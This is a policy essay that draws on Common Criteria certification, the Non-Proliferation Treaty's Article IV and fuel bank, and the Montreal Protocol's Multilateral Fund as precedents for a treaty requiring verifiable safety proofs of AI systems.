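A new issuer needs a set of national rules, a certification body to apply them and at least one laboratory approved by an independent accreditor. Fatima (2021), in *A survey on common criteria (CC) evaluating schemes for security assessment*, compared four countries' schemes. In Singapore, a laboratory had to meet the international standards for testing laboratories and for information security, and to show that it could evaluate products up to level 4. The British scheme sorted evaluators into trainees, qualified staff and specialists. Once its scheme is set up, a candidate country carries out trial evaluations while experts from existing issuers follow the work.

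Vendors' costs are much better documented than governments'. The certification body needs permanent staff, and the laboratories depend on vendors' fees, so a country with few vendors may struggle to keep even one laboratory in business. Sun and colleagues describe the number of certificates issued in Australia as trivial compared with the worldwide total. An employee of one Australian technology company told them that newcomers to security evaluation see no career path and want to leave as soon as possible, leaving only a small core. Australia has been issuing certificates for many years, and a country starting now would probably find it even harder to keep trained evaluators.

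Fatima reports that most developing countries find setting up a scheme, a certification body and a laboratory "extremely challenging". This is plausible, but the evidence is thin because the survey reviewed published documents from the United States, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands and Singapore, and didn't ask any developing country about its experience. The membership record is better evidence. All nine states that have joined since the middle of 2017 entered as accepting members, and only Poland has since become an issuer. Even with the resources of an EU member state, Poland took just over four years, from December 2018 to February 2023.

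### States that moved up and down

Since the end of January 2019, the number of accepting members in the arrangement has risen from 12 to 18, while the number of issuers is unchanged at 18. According to Common Criteria's *News and Events*, Poland and Qatar became issuers in early 2023, and the United Kingdom and New Zealand had already become accepting members. All six newcomers joined as accepting members.

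India is the best example of a developing country that gained influence by moving from accepting certificates to issuing them. It has issued them since September 2013, according to Onmanorama's *India assumes chair of Common Criteria Development Board (CCDB)* (2026). Its certification body has approved a router from the American company Cisco and, at level 3, one from the state's own telecommunications research centre. In April 2026 India began a two-year term as chair of the Development Board, which maintains the standard. New Kerala's *India to chair Common Criteria Development Board (CCDB) from 2026 to 2028* (2026) presents this as a chance to influence the standards and methods that other countries use.

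Malaysia's scheme has also attracted foreign business. It has certified products from local firms and data-management software from Cohesity, an American company. An issuer outside the richest countries can evidently earn fees from abroad, though most of the Malaysian certificates in the 2024 product list are at level 2, far below the levels that require formal methods.

The United Kingdom stopped issuing certificates in October 2019. Its National Cyber Security Centre explained that good security depends on much besides the evaluation of single products, that British vendors and buyers had shown little demand for certificates, and that running a scheme was no longer an appropriate use of its resources. New Zealand, which had shared a scheme with Australia, gave up its issuing status with effect from October 2021 to reflect how much effort it was putting in. (Fatima's survey, from the same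 year, still presented the British scheme as a model for newcomers.)

Neither country lost the ability to buy certified products, since accepting members recognise the same certificates as issuers do. Both therefore gave up little when they stopped issuing certificates. Members also have little reason to maintain laboratories for the common good, because each can leave the work to the others. States that built up the capacity to assess proofs might also stop after a few years, especially if the developers they had hoped to serve went to a larger country instead. If enough of them did, the remaining assessors would be the great powers that the objection was about.

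### Why recognition stops where it does

The Fort Fox data diode, a Dutch device that lets data pass in only one direction, such as out of a power station's control network but never into it, shows how the ceiling works in practice. Singapore certified it at level 4+ in 2020, and the Netherlands at level 7+ in 2023. Neither listing cites a collaborative profile, so other members would treat both certificates as equivalent to level 2. A foreign buyer may read the Dutch report and give the formal work full credit, but no member is required to do so.

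The ceiling can make formal work hard to justify commercially. At the industry rule of thumb of $1,000 per line of code for level 6, certifying a kernel the size of seL4 would cost $8.7 million, yet other members would have to recognise the certificate only up to level 2.

The general ceiling was higher under the May 2000 version, when members recognised certificates up to level 4 whether or not a collaborative profile existed. The present version, which BSI's *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA* dates to September 2014, kept level 4 only for collaborative profiles.

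The most likely explanation is that higher levels depend more on the evaluators' judgement. At level 2, a laboratory mostly tests the product and reads a basic description of its design. At higher levels, evaluators study the design in detail and try to break the product as a skilled attacker would, and two competent teams may well reach different verdicts. A collaborative profile leaves less room for disagreement because it comes with an agreed list of checks. SOG-IS (2010), a separate agreement among European states, also fits this explanation. Its members recognise certificates at higher levels in the technical domains listed in an annex, such as smart cards, because they have examined each other's work there more closely.

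Critics have questioned whether the laboratories are consistent even at the lower levels. Kaluvuri and colleagues noted that the arrangement then in force did not require monitoring of laboratories, and that national interests might affect a government's verdict on a product. They didn't test either concern because the certificates alone could not settle it. In a survey by Sun and colleagues, about 46% of the roughly 60 vendors who answered agreed that mutual recognition was lacking among the countries where they sold their products. Most of the survey's participants worked in Australia, and the complaints it quotes are mainly about differing national rules. The United States removes a product from its list after two years, while most countries wait five, and its scheme evaluates only products that conform to an approved profile. Such differences can cause trouble for a vendor even when the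 countries' laboratories are equally good.

The arrangement also has a national-security exception, which lets a member decline a certificate if recognising it would conflict with the member's own law, particularly for systems that handle classified information. Governments can be cautious outside that exception too. Canada accepts foreign laboratories' evaluations, but the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Common Criteria* advises buyers to treat a certificate as one part of a security review and to consider the vendor's reputation and country of origin as well.

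### What machine-checkable proofs would change

Suppose the makers of the data diode published a formal model of its design, a specification that nothing on the receiving side can influence the sending side, and a proof that the model meets the specification. An agency in Dhaka could run a proof checker and get the same answer as one in The Hague, without having to trust the proof's author or the Dutch laboratory. For this part of the evaluation, differences in laboratory quality would no longer justify a ceiling.

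People would still have to do the rest of the evaluation. Someone has to open the box to confirm that it contains no second cable, and someone has to visit the factory to see whether it builds what the model describes. Laboratories may do this work unevenly. At present a certificate carries one level for the whole evaluation, so a proof that anyone could repeat gets no more recognition abroad than an expert's opinion. Members could instead split the certificate, recognising a published proof in full wherever it came from and applying the ceiling only to what the evaluators had inspected by hand.

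Confidentiality would be an obstacle to splitting the work. Vendors now show their detailed designs to a laboratory under a non-disclosure agreement, but a foreign agency could repeat the check only if it also had the formal model. The seL4 team would have no difficulty sharing its model, but a company whose product is a trade secret, such as a frontier AI model, might prefer a certificate that nobody abroad could check. For accepting states to benefit from proofs, an agreement would have to require disclosure of the specification, the formal model and the proof, at least to the other governments.

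Product updates would also be a problem, because a certificate covers one version in certain configurations. The arrangement has a programme for assessing later changes without repeating the whole evaluation, but only 22% of the products that Kaluvuri and colleagues studied were in it. Among databases certified at level 4+, 85% of those outside the programme had publicly known vulnerabilities, compared with 25% of those in it. The flaws may not have affected the certified configurations, and vendors who maintain their certificates may write better software anyway. Even so, an accepting state that relies on an old certificate could easily be running a version that no laboratory has examined. Developers often update AI systems within months, which is less time than many of these evaluations take.

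A proof wouldn't affect the national-security exception either. A government that distrusts a foreign supplier of military software may worry about a hidden flaw in the hardware or in a future update, and it may also want to preserve its own industry. Even a perfect proof wouldn't remove those motives, so members probably wouldn't drop the ceiling altogether.

### What accepting states gain

An accepting state can choose from products that other countries have evaluated, without paying for its own laboratory. Cyprus joined as an accepting state in July 2025, and its Digital Security Authority lists consistent evaluation standards and a better supply of evaluated products among the arrangement's aims. An accepting state's only obligation is to recognise certificates, and it keeps the national-security exception.

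Its companies benefit as well. The Danish firm Arbit obtained a level 7+ certificate for its data diode from Germany, and the Hungarian firm Tresorit obtained one at level 4+ for encryption software from Italy. These vendors had to pay a laboratory licensed by another government and let it examine their designs. In several countries the certification body belongs to the defence or intelligence services. The American body is at Fort Meade under the Department of Defense, Canada's is part of its signals intelligence agency, and Spain's is within the National Intelligence Centre. A Danish company may be willing to show its design to German officials, but a government would probably object strongly to having a proof about its own power grid assessed in a rival country.

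Accepting members have a formal say in the rules. Every member has a place on the management committee, and the technical communities that write collaborative profiles publish their drafts for public comment. In November 2025, one community allowed three weeks for comments on new requirements for disk encryption. When the United Kingdom stopped issuing certificates, it said it would keep helping to write profiles for the technologies it cared about.

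Commenting on a draft profile takes experts, and most of them work where the laboratories are. The certification schemes of Sweden and Germany, both issuers, drafted the basic security requirements for the database profile in 2016. A profile serves as a specification, so whoever writes it decides which dangers the certificate covers. Sun and colleagues named artificial intelligence among the technologies that the standard still had to address, so accepting states could help write an AI profile from the first draft. The United Kingdom has the staff to do that. Ethiopia and Bangladesh have the same right to comment, but three weeks is a short comment period for an agency that would first have to find someone able to read the draft.

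## Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the offer of guaranteed nuclear fuel

The non-nuclear members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty gave up a whole class of weapon, far more than countries give up when they accept Common Criteria certificates without issuing their own. Many of them wanted civilian nuclear technology in return, and in Article IV the treaty's parties agreed to help share it. The United States later proposed a different trade, guaranteed reactor fuel for countries that agreed not to make their own. A proof requirement could similarly come with a promise to share the tools for finding proofs, or with a service that produces proofs for states without those tools.

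### A divide fixed by date

The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in July 1968 and now has 191 parties. The nuclear-weapon states promise not to pass on their weapons and to negotiate in good faith on disarmament, and all other parties promise not to acquire any. The text published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had manufactured and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only China, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States had done so. India exploded its first device in 1974, so it could join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state. Changing the date would require an amendment approved by a majority of the parties, and each of the five nuclear-weapon states could veto it.

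A proof requirement would have no such date and would divide states by capacity. The nuclear trade also divides states by capacity, and that division is a closer comparison than the one between states with and without the bomb. Most power reactors run on enriched uranium, which contains more of the easily split isotope than natural uranium does, and a plant that enriches uranium for reactors can also enrich it for weapons. Shaker (2016), in a history of the treaty first published in 1980, puts the capacity of the American enrichment plants at 17.1 million units of work a year and that of Britain's at 0.4 million.

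No clause of the treaty barred non-nuclear-weapon states from enriching uranium. Two of them, West Germany and the Netherlands, developed enrichment centrifuges together with Britain. Much of the later argument over Article IV has been about countries that couldn't enrich uranium, or whose suppliers didn't want them to.

### What Article IV recognises and what it promises

Under the first paragraph of Article IV, nothing in the treaty affects the "inalienable right" of all parties to research, produce and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. They hold this right without discrimination, provided they respect the ban on spreading or acquiring nuclear weapons. In *The Right to Peaceful Use of Nuclear Energy*, Goodman (2026), who worked on nuclear policy at the US State Department for 30 years, stresses that the treaty recognises a right that states already had. He adds that the right depends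 on accepting safeguards, which are monitoring by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The first paragraph does not oblige anyone to supply anything.

In the second paragraph of Article IV, all parties undertake to facilitate the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information, and have the right to take part in it. Parties "in a position to do so" must also help further develop peaceful uses of nuclear energy, especially in non-nuclear-weapon states and with consideration for poorer regions.

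Neither undertaking in Article IV specifies an amount, a deadline or a list of technologies, and nobody drew up a list of the states in a position to contribute. According to Shaker, the Soviet delegate thought the nuclear powers should come first among the contributors. Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, told American senators that countries would have to co-operate only as far as they were able, and that reciprocity might be a consideration. A few delegations, including Jamaica's, thought the exchange did not have to be reciprocal. A poor country with little to offer in return would prefer Jamaica's reading, but the text does not rule out Seaborg's.

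### The amendments

The first American and Soviet drafts of the treaty, in 1965, said almost nothing about peaceful uses. Timerbaev, a Soviet diplomat who worked on the issue at the time, describes in *Russia and Nuclear Nonproliferation, 1945-1968* (1999) how Article IV grew under pressure from states without the bomb. The two superpowers co-chaired the talks and decided which proposals to accept.

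| State | What it proposed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Mexico | A legal duty on nuclear powers to give technical assistance | The general duty to co-operate |
| Mexico | A right of access, alongside the right to participate | Not adopted |
| Nigeria | "Undertake to facilitate" in place of "have the right to participate in" | Both phrases went in |
| Italy | Periodic transfers of fissile material from the nuclear powers | Not adopted |
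| Italy | A paragraph protecting the supply of nuclear material and equipment | The words "equipment" and "materials" |
| Romania | A right held "on a basis of equality" | Dropped, after Canada called it redundant |
| Chile | Attention to the needs of less developed countries | The phrase about "developing areas" |

Mexico's delegate, Jorge Castañeda, argued that non-nuclear states were giving up experiments they might have carried out, so they should receive the scientific benefits of other countries' experiments. Nigeria's delegate argued that a right to take part in an exchange is worth nothing if those who have something to exchange can refuse to take part.

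Italy wanted something more concrete because it had little coal or oil and was building reactors that ran on enriched uranium, most of which came from the United States. It got two nouns added to Article IV. It also got a paragraph in the General Assembly resolution commending the treaty, to the effect that signatories would be able to acquire nuclear materials and processing equipment, but the paragraph is in the preamble and is not binding. Even so, Timerbaev reports, Seaborg complained that the "ransom" for the non-nuclear states' signatures was getting out of hand.

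Goodman reads the negotiating record as showing that the vagueness was deliberate. American negotiators had made clear that the undertaking would not override export laws or intellectual property, or compel any supplier to sell. A state that asks for "access to verification tools" in a treaty on proofs should expect the same treatment from countries whose companies own the best provers.

Some states tried again after the treaty had opened for signature. At a conference of non-nuclear-weapon states in September 1968, Switzerland asked for effective access to advanced nuclear technology, including the secret methods of enriching uranium. Spain's delegate complained that keeping such information secret went against the spirit of Article IV. Switzerland settled for a resolution inviting the nuclear powers to report from time to time on what they might declassify. Shaker saw no sign that the resolution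 had any effect. In October 1970 the United States showed some willingness to share its enrichment method with Western Europe, Canada, Australia and Japan, which he attributed to the rival centrifuge project of West Germany, the Netherlands and Britain.

### What the parties received

The best evidence that states have received the help Article IV promised is the IAEA's technical assistance. Goodman reports that the agency's yearly spending on it rose from $2.5 million in 1968 to $156 million in 2024. The 2024 figure is about 50% more than higher prices, a larger population and a larger IAEA membership would explain, so roughly $52 million of it is real growth.

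The $156 million is still a modest sum. If the IAEA divided it equally among the treaty's 186 non-nuclear-weapon parties, each would get about $840,000 a year, a little over a quarter of what the seL4 kernel and its correctness proof cost. Rich members don't need the help, so poorer ones can get more. But the money pays for training, laboratory equipment and hospital projects, and nobody could build a power station with it. Its uses include radiation therapy for cancer and the release of sterilised insects to suppress sleeping sickness and screwworm. Goodman describes such applications as nearly universal.

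Nuclear power has spread from six countries in 1968 to 31 today, mostly through agreements between governments and contracts between companies. Governments that wanted reactors and could pay for them would probably have bought many of the same reactors without Article IV.

The treaty is partly responsible for the assistance. Donors have given extra money to projects in treaty members as a visible benefit of joining, and the United States and Japan helped launch a new fund for this at the 2010 review conference. However, the IAEA, founded in 1957, is older than the treaty, and for a long time countries outside the treaty could get many of the same benefits. Suppliers had to require safeguards on what they sold to India, Pakistan or Israel, but not on those countries' other nuclear activities. Timerbaev dates the suppliers' agreement to end this practice to 1992–93, so for more than twenty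 years a government could stay out of the treaty and still import nuclear equipment.

Access to civilian technology may also have done little to persuade states to renounce the bomb. In Asterisk, Carl Robichaud, who has funded nuclear security work for many years, attributes the small number of nuclear-armed states to security guarantees for allies, export controls, the threat of sanctions or force, and a strong norm against acquiring the weapons. He mentions peaceful uses as part of the treaty but doesn't list them among the causes. Article IV probably made many governments feel better about a decision they had made on other grounds.

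### The dispute over export controls

After India tested what it called a peaceful nuclear explosive in 1974, exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Its guidelines go beyond the treaty. They cover equipment with both nuclear and ordinary uses, and are strictest for enrichment and reprocessing, the extraction of plutonium from used fuel.

National laws went further. Shaker explains that the US Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 required every country with an American nuclear co-operation agreement to renegotiate it. Washington also suspended exports of enrichment and reprocessing technology. Customers that had signed the treaty on one understanding of the trade found that Congress had changed the terms. Many developing countries objected at a special session of the UN General Assembly the same year. In its final document, the session agreed by consensus, though only in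 general terms, that all states should have access to nuclear technology, equipment and materials for peaceful purposes.

Goodman thinks the complaints are mostly unfounded. He writes that there is "little empirical evidence" that export controls infringe developing countries' rights. The growth of assistance and of nuclear power supports this view, since a general embargo would have prevented both. Suppliers add that controls make co-operation easier, because an exporter who expects no misuse is more willing to sell.

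Goodman and Timerbaev report that the developing countries' case rests partly on the treaty's wording, which doesn't distinguish between "sensitive" technology and the rest. The first paragraph of Article IV refers to the ban on spreading weapons, but the second, on exchange, doesn't, so some governments have argued that the ban does not limit the exchange. The suppliers reply that this reading defeats the treaty's purpose. The United Kingdom took their side in a statement recorded in a United Nations transcript, saying that the treaty confers no standalone right to enrichment or reprocessing. FAS's *Fighting Proliferation*, an American commentary, concedes that the clause on exchange seems at odds with the articles against spreading weapons.

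The suppliers have the better argument on the treaty's wording, because the drafters considered duties of supply and left them out. Goodman's claim about harm is weaker than it sounds. A government that expects a refusal may never apply for a licence, and a project that never starts leaves no record. Goodman himself says that the leading suppliers have used export controls to limit the spread of enrichment technology. Those controls did keep it from some countries that wanted it, and the remaining dispute is whether those countries were entitled to it.

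A similar dispute could easily arise over proofs. If a treaty promised the fullest possible exchange of verification tools, and a country with a leading prover then restricted its export because the prover can also find exploitable flaws in software, both sides could cite the treaty. They would have less to dispute if the treaty listed what every party must receive, such as proof checkers, libraries of definitions, and provers up to a stated level of ability.

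### Fuel in exchange for restraint

In February 2004 President George W. Bush proposed that countries that renounced enrichment and reprocessing should have reliable access to reactor fuel. This looked like a good deal for most of them, because an enrichment plant is expensive and hard to build, and a country with one or two reactors can buy fuel more cheaply than make it.

Goodman reports that some governments nevertheless suspected the offer was an attempt to take away a right they had under Article IV. The exchange was also unequal, because a country that gives up its enrichment programme loses staff and experience that would take years to rebuild, while a supplier can stop deliveries in a day. The United States had changed its supply terms by law in 1978.

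Part-ownership of a foreign plant hadn't offered much protection either. Iran held a tenth of Eurodif, a multinational enrichment company whose plant was in France. Shaker records that when Iran tried to withdraw, a Paris court blocked $2 billion in November 1979 to cover the expected loss. The court may well have been right about the contract, but France had both the plant and the courts. In the same period, many Western European governments were buying enrichment services from both the Soviet Union and the United States so that neither could cut them off completely.

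### The fuel bank in Kazakhstan

The IAEA's own fuel bank began as a private initiative. According to NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear threats, its co-chairman Sam Nunn took the plan to the investor Warren Buffett, who agreed to back it. They estimated the cost at $150 million. The IAEA's board approved the bank on 3 December 2010, and the first uranium arrived in 2019.

The bank holds up to 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, which can fuel reactors but can't be used in bombs, at a metal plant in Oskemen in north-eastern Kazakhstan. An IAEA official quoted in The Times of Central Asia puts the stock at about one complete core for a 1,000-megawatt reactor. The IAEA estimates such a reactor can power a large city for three years. Donors including NTI, the United States, the European Union, the United Arab Emirates, Kuwait, Norway and Kazakhstan paid the full cost. The IAEA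 at first expected their $150 million to cover at least ten years of operation, but the later estimate is at least twenty.

A country can draw on the bank if it meets three conditions, which the IAEA set out in advance:

- its supply of fuel for a nuclear power plant has broken down;
- it cannot get fuel on the market, from another government or in any other way;
- it has a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA and is complying with it.

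The IAEA's Director General decides whether a request qualifies. The country then pays the full cost of restocking the bank, so the bank protects it against being refused fuel but does not lower the price.

The main difference from the American offer of 2004 is that these conditions do not require a state to give up enrichment. Arms Control Today (2015) reports that when the board approved the bank, it and the member states stressed that such guarantees would add to the rights in Article IV. A government could therefore accept the guarantee without conceding anything in the older argument over Article IV.

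No country appears to have drawn on the fuel bank so far. It may not be needed, since the market has several suppliers and Russia, Britain and the United States have their own guarantee schemes or reserves. The bank may also be working as intended, because a supplier gains less by cutting off a customer who can get fuel elsewhere. The record of withdrawals can't show which explanation is right, and both may be partly true.

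The bank also has practical limits that aren't part of its conditions. It holds enough uranium for one reactor core, which is not much if a political crisis cuts off several countries at once. The uranium is also far from most of the reactors that might need it. In the IAEA's *Fully stocked and operational*, the official in charge recalls that the first shipment took more than four weeks to travel from France, by ship to Russia and then by train. She saw the trip as useful practice for sending fuel out the same way. The war in Ukraine has presumably made that route less attractive.

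### Whether civilian help spread the bomb

Suppliers restrict enrichment because they fear that civilian help will end up in weapons programmes. The United States once shared civilian nuclear technology widely, under the Atoms for Peace programme that President Eisenhower launched in 1953. Röhrlich writes in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that the United States wanted to prevent the spread of weapons, but also to make nuclear development look legitimate and to shape the new world order. Robichaud writes in Asterisk that this sharing accelerated the spread of plants able to make bomb fuel.

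The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann compared countries by the civilian nuclear co-operation they had received, and argues that recipients were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially when they faced a military threat. Matthew Kroenig, also a political scientist, studied sensitive transfers, such as help with enrichment or reprocessing. Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow later studied the IAEA's own technical assistance and found a link between help with the fuel cycle and weapons programmes. That finding is uncomfortable for the agency, though much of its work, such as cancer treatment and pest control, is unrelated to the fuel cycle.

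It is hard to separate cause and effect in such comparisons, because a government that already wants a bomb has every reason to ask for civilian help first. The ambition may therefore explain the assistance. Researchers can adjust for a country's enemies, wealth and industry, but not for its leaders' secret intentions. There are also so few weapons programmes to study that judging two or three countries differently could change an estimate considerably. Nicholas Miller, another political scientist, argues that nuclear power programmes have rarely led to weapons, partly because a country with a civilian programme attracts more scrutiny and has more to lose from sanctions.

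Most countries that received civilian help never built a bomb. By Robichaud's count, only North Korea, Pakistan and South Africa acquired nuclear weapons after 1974, and South Africa later dismantled its weapons. So assistance may well have raised the risk in a few places, mainly where it involved making fuel, without making proliferation likely in general. For formal safety proofs, this would favour sharing ordinary tools freely and limiting any restrictions to the most powerful provers.

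### The review conference of 2026

The parties review the treaty about every five years. The latest conference ended in New York on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document, as did those of 2015 and 2022. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, attribute the impasse mainly to a sentence in the final draft under which Iran could "never seek, develop or acquire" nuclear weapons. Diplomats told them that the United States insisted on language faulting Iran. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities. The president of the conference, Do Hung Viet, concluded that there was no consensus and never put the draft to the delegates.

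The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that the draft had a section on peaceful uses and kept general language about attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities. The disarmament section was cut most heavily between the first version and the last. Iran presents the attacks as a violation of its right to peaceful nuclear energy, but the conference didn't fail over technical assistance or export controls, so its failure is poor evidence for or against Article IV as a bargain.

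NTI's *Three Strikes* (2026) argues that the treaty's exchange of restraint for technology and disarmament looks increasingly one-sided. The disarmament promise seems weaker than the technology one, since funding for technical assistance has at least kept growing.

### From fuel to proofs

Article V of the treaty is a closer precedent for a proving service than Article IV, although nothing came of it. In the 1960s American and Soviet engineers hoped to use nuclear explosions to dig canals and release trapped gas. Brazil tried twice to amend Article IV so that every party could make nuclear explosives for such work. The superpowers refused but offered a service through which nuclear-weapon states would make the benefits of such explosions available to the others, under an international body. The charge would be as low as possible and exclude research and development costs. Under principles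 the United States had put forward in 1967, the devices would stay in the nuclear powers' hands.

The IAEA held five technical meetings on peaceful nuclear explosions, approved rules for observing them and set up a unit in its secretariat. Egypt studied whether blasting could help carry Mediterranean water into a desert depression to generate electricity. But Timerbaev writes that no country ever officially requested an explosion, because contamination was a danger and there was no convincing need. The United States had stopped testing such explosives by 1973, after finding that conventional methods worked better.

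Negotiators on a proof requirement could copy the price rule. Training a strong prover is likely to be expensive, but each additional proof costs mainly computing time, so many poor states could afford a service that charged only for that time. The drafters of 1968 attached their most specific promise to a technology that turned out to be useless, so a treaty on proofs that lists promised tools would need revising every few years, especially as finding proofs may soon be cheap.

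The fuel bank is harder to copy. Uranium keeps for years and the same stock could serve many customers, but a proof covers only one version of one system. Nobody can stockpile proofs, so a service would have to keep a prover, computers and staff in reserve. The fuel bank can also sit unused because states can normally buy fuel on a working market. There is no comparable market in proofs about AI systems, so a proving service would be most states' regular supplier from the start, and $150 million would not last long. At seL4's cost per line, it would pay for about 414,000 lines of verified code, or about 1.2 million at the lower cost expected for a second kernel. AI provers should lower the cost, but these figures are for conventional software, and nobody knows what a proof about a capable AI system would cost.

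A country that draws on the fuel bank gets cylinders of uranium, and a fuel plant still has to make the uranium into assemblies that fit the country's reactor. A proving service would leave a similar but larger job undone, because it could not decide what the specification should be or find out whether the world model was accurate. Funding for such a service should include money for engineers in the states that use it. These states would be better off than fuel buyers in one respect, since they could check the proofs themselves.

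The conditions for using the service matter as much as its size. Like the fuel bank, the service could publish its conditions beforehand and not require users to give up their own provers. Such a requirement would revive the suspicions of 2004 and keep states dependent on a service they might later lose. A rule like the bank's third condition, that users must be complying with the agreement, seems reasonable, but someone has to judge compliance. A state in a dispute with the great powers would want that judgment made by a body in which other states also vote.

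Free tools such as Lean and Isabelle give states no reason to join a treaty that requires proofs, because governments can already download them without accepting that requirement. Reactor sales to countries outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty likewise gave those countries little reason to sign. Open tools would make the requirement fairer to the states that join, but the inducement would have to come from things that a treaty body can withhold, such as computing time, training places or recognition of a state's proofs abroad.

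A supplier can't easily take back what has been published, which gives publication an advantage over any promise of access. The American law of 1978 restricted only information that was not available to the public. If the states without strong provers pooled some money for an open prover, they would own it and no export rule could take it away. They might also find, as Western Europe did in 1970, that the leading supplier becomes more generous once it has a competitor.

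## The Montreal Protocol's fund: paying poorer states to comply

In 1990 the parties to the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, amended it so that rich countries would pay what compliance added to poorer countries' costs. This was a more definite promise than Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which committed nobody to a particular sum. The protocol restricts chemicals that destroy ozone, mainly chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers put in refrigerators and air conditioners because they were cheap and safe to handle. A few chemical companies in rich countries made the substitutes. Dialogue Earth reports that the American company DuPont had 25% of the CFC market in the late 1970s and applied for more than 20 patents on alternatives around the time governments signed the protocol. A developing country that joined would have to give up a cheap chemical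 and buy a more expensive one, possibly from the same company. A state that had to buy its safety proofs from a foreign AI developer would be in a similar position.

### Why India and China held out

DeSombre's *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* (2000) explains that the original treaty gave developing countries extra time and acknowledged that they needed money and technology, but didn't specify how they would get either. By the time of the London negotiations, Mexico, Nigeria and Venezuela were the only developing countries with major CFC use that had joined. Rich countries' industries had caused the ozone depletion, and many of the substitutes sold for five to ten times the price of the CFCs they replaced. India and China could also make CFCs themselves, so they had little to fear from members refusing to sell to them. One forecast at the time was that the two countries would use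 a third of the world's CFCs by 2008, which would have undone much of what the members achieved.

India wanted the treaty to compel companies to share their technology. According to an opinion article in The Hindu, the chief American negotiator, Richard Benedick, recalled in his memoir that industrialised countries saw this demand as "environmental blackmail". The demand failed after China softened its position. In June 1990 the parties agreed in London on a fund and a weaker clause on technology. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that, after days of heated argument over the wording, China announced it would support joining, and India's environment minister, Maneka Gandhi, did the same a day later. India became a party in 1992, after China.

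### More time to comply

Developing countries could delay compliance by ten years if they used less than 0.3 kilograms of the main controlled chemicals per person a year and stayed below that level during the delay. This hardly constrained a populous country. India had about 850 million people in 1990, so it could have used about 255,000 tonnes a year, over a fifth of the world's 1986 consumption as reported in Down To Earth's *The road ahead*.

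The parties later set a separate timetable for hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which damage ozone less than CFCs and served as a stopgap replacement for them. The dates below come from the amended treaty text in NUS Centre for International Law's *1987 Montreal Protocol* (2019). Each group has its own baseline.

| HCFC consumption allowed, as a share of the baseline | Richer countries | Developing countries |
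|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1996 | 2013 |
| 90% | | 2015 |
| 65% | 2004 | 2020 |
| 32.5% | | 2025 |
| 25% | 2010 | |
| 10% | 2015 | |
| None, apart from small allowances such as servicing old equipment | 2020 | 2030 |

The delay, which shrinks from 17 years at the start to 10 at the end, gives developing countries time to watch others try the substitutes first.

Developing countries' grace period for CFCs ended in July 1999 with a freeze at each country's average consumption for 1995–97, which had the awkward side effect of giving a higher limit to countries that used more in those years. The Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the 5th Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* records the head of the UN Environment Programme telling delegates that developing members' consumption had risen by 54%. Much of that growth would probably have happened anyway as more people bought refrigerators, but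 the rules gave no government a reason to slow it.

### What the fund pays for

The Ozone Secretariat's *Article 10* requires the Multilateral Fund to meet "all agreed incremental costs" of developing countries' compliance. An incremental cost is what a country or firm spends to comply beyond what it would have spent anyway. The Fund covers these costs through grants or cheap loans. Its money comes mainly from richer members, in proportion to their United Nations dues, and must be additional to other aid.

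Imagine a factory that fills refrigerators with 20 tonnes of CFCs a year, bought at $2 a kilogram. Its filling machine is worn out. Another CFC machine would cost $300,000, and one that works with a substitute would cost $500,000, so the incremental cost of the equipment is $200,000. The substitute costs $10 a kilogram, which adds $160,000 a year. If the fund covers two years of the higher price, the factory gets $520,000, and if it covers four years, $840,000. Donors might also want to subtract the value of any electricity the new design saves. The word "agreed" matters because the formula leaves such questions to negotiation.

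A case from India shows how much depends on the baseline. An institute in Hyderabad had developed its own process for making HFC-134a, the leading substitute for CFCs in cooling equipment, and India asked for $2.8 million to build a plant. According to India Environment Portal's *Monkeying with money*, the fund's officials found the project ineligible because it would set up a new factory rather than replace an existing one. They offered to reconsider once the fund had a policy on research. The decision made sense under the formula, since without the treaty India would not have built the plant or an equivalent one. But India could more easily get money to convert factories with foreign technology than to end its reliance on that technology. The article is hostile to the fund, but DeSombre, who is not, also finds that much of the money went to suppliers in developed countries.

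In 1996, China asked for money to convert one plant making halons, ozone-depleting chemicals used in fire extinguishers, while it was building others. The fund's rules allowed this. Its committee eventually refused such requests and made plants built after August 1995 ineligible for conversion money. To get money to close or convert a plant, a country also had to show that its total consumption of the chemical made there would fall.

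### Technology, and what happens when help doesn't arrive

The Ozone Secretariat's *Article 10A* commits every party to take "every practicable step" to ensure that the best substitutes reach developing countries quickly and under "fair and most favourable conditions". This is more specific than Article IV, but it doesn't specify a price. A government can plausibly say that ordering a private company to license a patent cheaply isn't practicable.

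A paragraph added in London gave developing countries more protection. It recognises that their capacity to comply "will depend upon" the financial help and technology transfer. If a developing country has done what it can but is unable to comply because the help was inadequate, it may notify the treaty's secretariat. The parties then consider the matter, including the donors' performance, at their next meeting, and nobody can start non-compliance proceedings against that country until they do. The paragraph does not cancel the country's obligation to comply.

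This clause helps the recipients but is slightly dangerous for everyone else. The extra CFCs released during a year's delay do limited harm. If a similar clause let a state run powerful AI without a proof while it waited for help, even one system might do much more harm. For the same reason, negotiators could offer a ten-year grace period only for systems whose failure would be tolerable.

### Limits on trade with outsiders

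Members had to stop importing the main controlled chemicals from non-members in 1990 and stop exporting to them in 1993. The bans later extended to other chemicals and to some products containing them. Members also agreed to discourage exports of the technology for making the chemicals and to give no new subsidies or credits for such exports.

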